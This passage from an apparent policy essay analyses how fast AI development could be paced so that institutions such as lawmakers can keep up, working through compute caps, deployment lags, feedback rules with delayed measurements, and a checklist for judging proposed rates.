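Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today, all of whom will die without some great advance in medicine, so he compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal illness. Waiting can make the operation safer, but some patients will die before it happens.

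A much simplified version shows how this produces a date. If success brings very long lives, a person's prospects are proportional to the chance of living to see superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it goes well. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile as long as

fall in risk during the year > yearly death rate × (1 − current risk)

About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the current risk is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 0.64 percentage points (80 percent of 0.8) in the next year. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls by two points in the first year, and the best delay is about ten years, by which time the risk is about 7 percent. If research removes only 3 percent of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls by 0.6 points in the first year, so even a short delay isn't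 worthwhile.

The pace therefore depends on how quickly safety improves, which nobody can measure well. It also depends on leaving out future generations. Including them would usually mean waiting longer, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would harm them much less. Institutional lags affect the pace only if slow institutions make superintelligence more dangerous.

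Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. Institutions would find that order difficult. In the earlier comparison of three schedules, fast progress followed by a stop produced the highest peak deficit, and the deficit fell afterwards only because the stop lasted five years. After a brief pause, the deficit would still be near its peak when the most powerful systems came into use.

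## Writing the pacing rule and working it through with numbers

Any number in a pacing rule will be partly wrong, and the form of the rule determines what the error affects. Under a fixed yearly rate, AI advances on schedule, but the error changes the size of the adaptation deficit. If each step in AI progress has to wait until institutions have caught up, the deficit stays within its limit, but AI falls behind schedule. A feedback rule, which slows AI as the deficit rises, splits the error between the deficit and the schedule.

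*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction for rules about catastrophic risk. A rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power sets the dates but lets the risk vary, while a ceiling on monthly risk lets the dates vary. A government can promise both a ceiling and a date only if it knows the slowest pace at which safety research might work. In Gan's scenario, companies need about 17 months of full-time safety research to bring the most advanced model under the ceiling, and they have at most 30 months. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. Likewise, a government that promises both a maximum deficit and a date for some level of AI has to know how slowly institutions might adapt.

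| Rule | What regulators must measure | Who can game it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly rate | AI progress, or the computing power behind it | Companies, by improving whatever the unit leaves out | Everyone complies while the deficit grows |
| Steps with waits | The size of each step, and whether the conditions hold | Companies, by splitting one step into several; whoever certifies the conditions | Waits that never end, or that officials waive |
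| Feedback on the deficit | AI progress and adaptation, again and again | Companies, and institutions that want AI to slow down | Swings between near-stops and rushes |

### The forms in current proposals

A fixed limit requires the least information. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that, starting in January 2027, companies spend at most 15 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable. In their example of a company under no limit, the share is 64 percent. They estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. But the cap limits only the share of computing power, so AI progress could speed up again as companies bought more chips. Companies could also evade the cap by relabeling their research. Larsen and Dean accept that simple disclosures would not prevent this, but think tougher audits could limit the error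 to about 6 percent.

Committing to a fixed rule early may do less harm than one would expect. In a companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a government chooses constant shares of computing power before it knows how safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, this government did almost as well as one that already knew, unless the safety research also made AI more capable.

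Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by making ten small improvements, none of them "significant". A five-month delay would give a legislature that needs five years about 8 percent of that time. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up.

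The AI Futures Project suggests a longer lag, in which companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine such a lag with a compute cap, because the cap slows AI immediately and the lag's effects last longer.

These waits end on a date, whether or not institutions are ready. A wait that ends only when certain conditions are met protects institutions better, but someone has to decide whether the conditions have been met. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, raises a related problem with companies' promises to pause if their rivals do. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others were doing, which companies tend not to do. Officials may not be much better at acting on such evidence. The EU postponed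 the duties for high-risk AI when the standards were late, and it could just as easily have declared a condition met.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as feedback in which AI development goes faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when it would overwhelm institutions, but adds that nobody knows how to put this into practice. The AI Futures Project offers a partial answer, which would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish. The government would adjust these minimums as it measured AI capabilities, ideally keeping some tests private to make cheating harder. But this rule responds only to capability, so it would stay the same if institutions stopped adapting.

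Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a theoretical case for a limit that changes with the evidence. In their model, a company develops a technology that nobody can undo. The company knows more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. The regulator caps how far the technology can grow in each period, and revises the cap as it learns more. They prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, and that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. Roughly, a company that stays below the cap does so because it sees a reason for caution, and its caution protects everyone else too. They say the result still holds if waiting also gives governments time to write laws.

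The proof supports the form of the rule but doesn't supply the number. The regulator has to work out the best path from its own information, and in the model it always knows the current level of the technology. A real regulator would learn it late, and companies would try to influence the measurements. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms that learned a regulation's limits. Rules designed to resist gaming reduced the harm, but firms still operated at the edge of what was allowed. Feedback on the deficit would also give an agency that wanted slower AI an incentive to let its own backlog grow.

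### Why late measurements make a regulator overcorrect

Suppose institutions can absorb one doubling of AI capability a year, and regulators want to keep the deficit at three doublings. When the deficit is above three, they set the permitted pace below one doubling a year, and when it is below three, they set it higher. The *strength* of the correction is how many doublings a year they take off for each doubling of excess deficit. If their figures are out of date, they correct for an excess that may no longer exist:

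change in the excess per year = −strength × the excess one delay ago

A standard result in control theory is that the deficit settles down only if

strength × delay < π ÷ 2 ≈ 1.57

with the delay in years. Above that, each swing is larger than the last. With a strength of 1, the longest safe delay is about 19 months.

For example, suppose the deficit has been steady at 3.5 doublings when the rule starts, and the strength is 1. With a delay of six months, the deficit is within a tenth of a doubling of the target after a year, and stays there. With a delay of two years, regulators keep slowing AI long after the deficit has reached the target, so it falls to 2.25 doublings in year three. They then let AI speed up for too long, and the deficit reaches about 4.0 in year seven, higher than when they started. Two years later, because of that peak, the rule requires AI progress to stop.

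Institutions that work faster when they are further behind would dampen these swings. But a two-year delay is quite plausible. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon and sometimes publishes the result much later. Figures on courts and regulators arrive more slowly. If regulators survey institutions once a year, the figures can be a year old before the next survey. It could easily take another six months to publish the results and six more for companies to change their plans.

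Delay can also tempt companies to cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that the longer a company's rivals take to respond, the larger the lead it can build by breaking a pacing agreement.

Regulators would also react to errors in the measurements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is 3.6 doublings wide, more than the whole tolerated deficit in the example. A change of method can also raise the estimates without any change in the AI. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28 to 47 percent, or up to about half a doubling. Regulators could reduce the noise by averaging the results for several models, but waiting for those models would lengthen the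 delay.

Central banks have the same problem when they change interest rates, because the effect on prices comes much later. The economist Milton Friedman called the lags in monetary policy "long and variable" and concluded that a central bank trying to steady the economy could easily make it less stable. He recommended letting the money supply grow at a constant rate instead.

The arithmetic partly supports Friedman's argument. The rule avoids overshooting only if strength × delay stays below about 0.37. With a two-year delay, that allows a strength of only 0.18, so an excess deficit of one doubling would slow AI by less than a fifth of a doubling per year. Feedback that weak differs little from a fixed rate. Most central banks kept adjusting their policy anyway, and they try to act on forecasts instead of waiting for the data. AI regulators could act on forecasts only if they had a reliable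 model of how institutions adapt.

### The whole conversion, with its uncertainty

The next table works through the task for one case, lawmaking. It shows which inputs are measured, which are estimated, and which somebody has to choose.

| Step | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Doublings of AI's time horizon on software tasks | Chosen |
| Historical lag | 5–7 years, from the EU AI Act | Measured, though the last two years are still a schedule |
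| Correction for speed | Raises the upper end to 10 years | Estimated |
| Dependencies | Lower the lower end to 3 years | Estimated |
| Binding institution | Lawmaking, including the detailed rules and enforcement | Estimated |
| Tolerated deficit | 1–4 doublings | Chosen |
| Adjustment between fields | None | Estimated |
| Resulting rate | 0.1–1.33 doublings a year | Calculated |

Correcting for speed makes the lag longer here. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196.5 days, or 1.9 doublings a year, so the EU was already working under fast change. A pacing rule would slow AI down, and lawmakers may take longer when they are under less pressure. If the lag's responsiveness to speed is 0.25 and AI slows to 0.4 doublings a year, a seven-year lag becomes about ten years.

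The three-year figure assumes that almost all the work can happen in parallel. The EU took about three years from proposing the Act to adopting it. If standards bodies, national authorities and companies had done all their preparation in that time, enforcement could have begun soon afterwards. This assumption is optimistic, because a standards body cannot finish its work while the text is still changing.

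Lawmaking sets the limit only because of the deficits chosen. On the earlier figures, outside evaluation allows 1.6 doublings a year, more than lawmaking allows at any point in its range. If lawmaking lags by 5.5 years, evaluation would set the limit instead if people accepted laws about nine doublings out of date. Someone who trusts emergency powers and voluntary codes to fill the gap might accept that. This would fit the earlier judgement that security and evaluation probably set the limit for now.

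The table does not adjust for differences between fields because AI is improving at hacking and computer use about as fast as at software. Self-driving improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year up to 2025, so a limit near the top of the range would not affect it, but one near the bottom would slow it too.

The limits on the rate follow from the extreme values:

lowest rate = 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 doublings a year

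highest rate = 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 doublings a year

The target rate could be anywhere from one doubling every ten years to one every nine months, a thirteenfold range. A middle estimate, with a tolerated deficit of two doublings and a lag of 5.5 years, gives 0.36 doublings a year, or one every 33 months. The extremes are unlikely because both inputs would have to be at the end of their range. If the inputs are independent and each is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the rate lies between 0.15 and 0.89 doublings a year, which is still a sixfold range.

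The latest measurements put the doubling time at 3.5 to 4 months, which is 3.0 to 3.4 doublings a year. Even the highest target rate in the range is less than half the current rate, and the middle estimate is about a ninth to an eighth of it. The calculation is too imprecise to set a speed limit, but it does show that AI is now progressing faster than the rule allows for lawmaking on any of these assumptions. Someone defending the current pace with a three-year lag would have to accept laws at least nine doublings behind, suited to AI that handles tasks about 1/500 as long, or argue that lawmaking shouldn't limit the pace or that time horizon exaggerates what lawmakers have to deal with.

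The tolerated deficit contributes slightly more to the range than the lag does, because its highest value is four times its lowest, compared with 3.3 times for the lag. Even if researchers established that the lag was exactly 5.5 years, the permitted rate would still range from 0.18 to 0.73 doublings a year, depending on the deficit tolerated.

The calculation also assumes that institutions start with no more than the tolerated deficit. At METR's long-run pace, a 5.5-year lag implies they are already about ten doublings behind, so the rate would have to be lower at first.

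### Where in the range to start

Suppose the true limit is the middle estimate, 0.36 doublings a year, but nobody knows this. If regulators start at the strict end and relax the limit after three years, AI will be about 0.8 doublings behind where it could safely have been. At today's pace, companies could make that up in about three months, but that would be too late for people who needed better medicines in the meantime.

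If regulators start at the loose end of the range, with institutions two doublings behind, the deficit reaches 4.2 doublings after three years. They can then tighten the limit to 0.36, but the deficit takes another eight years to fall to 2.5. The case for starting strict is that regulators can correct an overly strict limit faster than an overly loose one. Yohe found a similar asymmetry for climate targets.

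Gan's results on safety research suggest the same thing. In the scenario, a company that goes at full speed runs a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If it pauses capability research for a year at the beginning and moves the computing power to safety, the risk falls to 15 percent. A pause towards the end of the period adds risk instead, because dangerous models are already in use. But waiting to pause is better by a few percentage points if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Lawmakers could be in that position if they have to see what stronger AI does before they know which laws it needs. All these risk figures are based on forecasters' judgement.

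A strict initial limit is also harder to sustain politically. Companies and countries have more reason to break a limit that holds them far below what they could do, and unused chips would let them catch up quickly. A loose initial limit avoids this at first, but regulators would have to tighten it later, using evidence that is likely to be ambiguous and despite opposition from companies that have already invested in going faster.

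Steps with waits are probably the best choice while the range is so wide, because they don't require anyone to know the lag in advance. Regulators could allow one doubling at a time, with a minimum wait of nine months, based on the loosest rate in the range. After that, the wait would end once outside evaluators had finished their reports and tests showed that, for example, hospital defences held against AI two doublings behind the newest models. If these conditions were still unmet after 33 months, the middle estimate, the legislature would have to vote on whether to keep waiting, so the wait could not end or continue by default. Each wait would also show how long institutions actually took to adapt, a measurement missing from every calculation so far.

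The main practical difficulty is telling when AI has advanced by one doubling, since the uncertainty about a single model can span 3.6 doublings. Regulators could instead define the step by computing power. If the logarithm of the time horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues derive, one doubling corresponds to 1.4 to 2 times as much compute at the ratios calculated earlier. Auditors could count compute in advance, and counting the total since the last step would stop companies from splitting one large step into several small ones. Regulators would still have to update the ratio as algorithms improved.

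### A checklist for someone else's rate

1. *What does the limit count?* Check whether it covers experiments and models used only inside the company, as well as the final training run.

2. *When does the lag start and end?* A proposal that counts the EU AI Act only up to its adoption, and not to its enforcement, allows about twice the speed.

3. *How fast was the technology changing when someone measured the lag?* The proposal should say whether it expects institutions to speed up or slow down under the new limit, and why.

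4. *Why does this institution set the limit?* Ask what harm follows if it is late, and whether another body could act in its place or more staff would speed it up.

5. *How large a deficit does the rate imply?* If the proposal doesn't give one, multiply its rate by the lag. One doubling a year with a six-year lag means accepting laws suited to AI with 1/64 of the current time horizon.

6. *Who chose that deficit, and who bears the harm?* A company that profits from faster progress and a hospital that might lose its patients' records are likely to choose different numbers.

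7. *What happens to the existing backlog?* A rate that would keep the deficit at three doublings may take more than a decade to bring it down from ten.

8. *How old will the data be when someone acts on them?* For a feedback rule, multiply the delay in years by the strength of the correction. If the result is above 1.57, expect growing swings.

9. *What happens if the limit fails?* Look for a plan for the chips that companies will have bought by then, and ask how much of the saved time would be left if they used them all at once.

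10. *Would the policy change at the other end of the range?* Recalculate the rate with the shortest plausible lag and the largest acceptable deficit, and then with the reverse. If AI is too fast in both cases, the case for slowing down is stronger than the case for any particular number.
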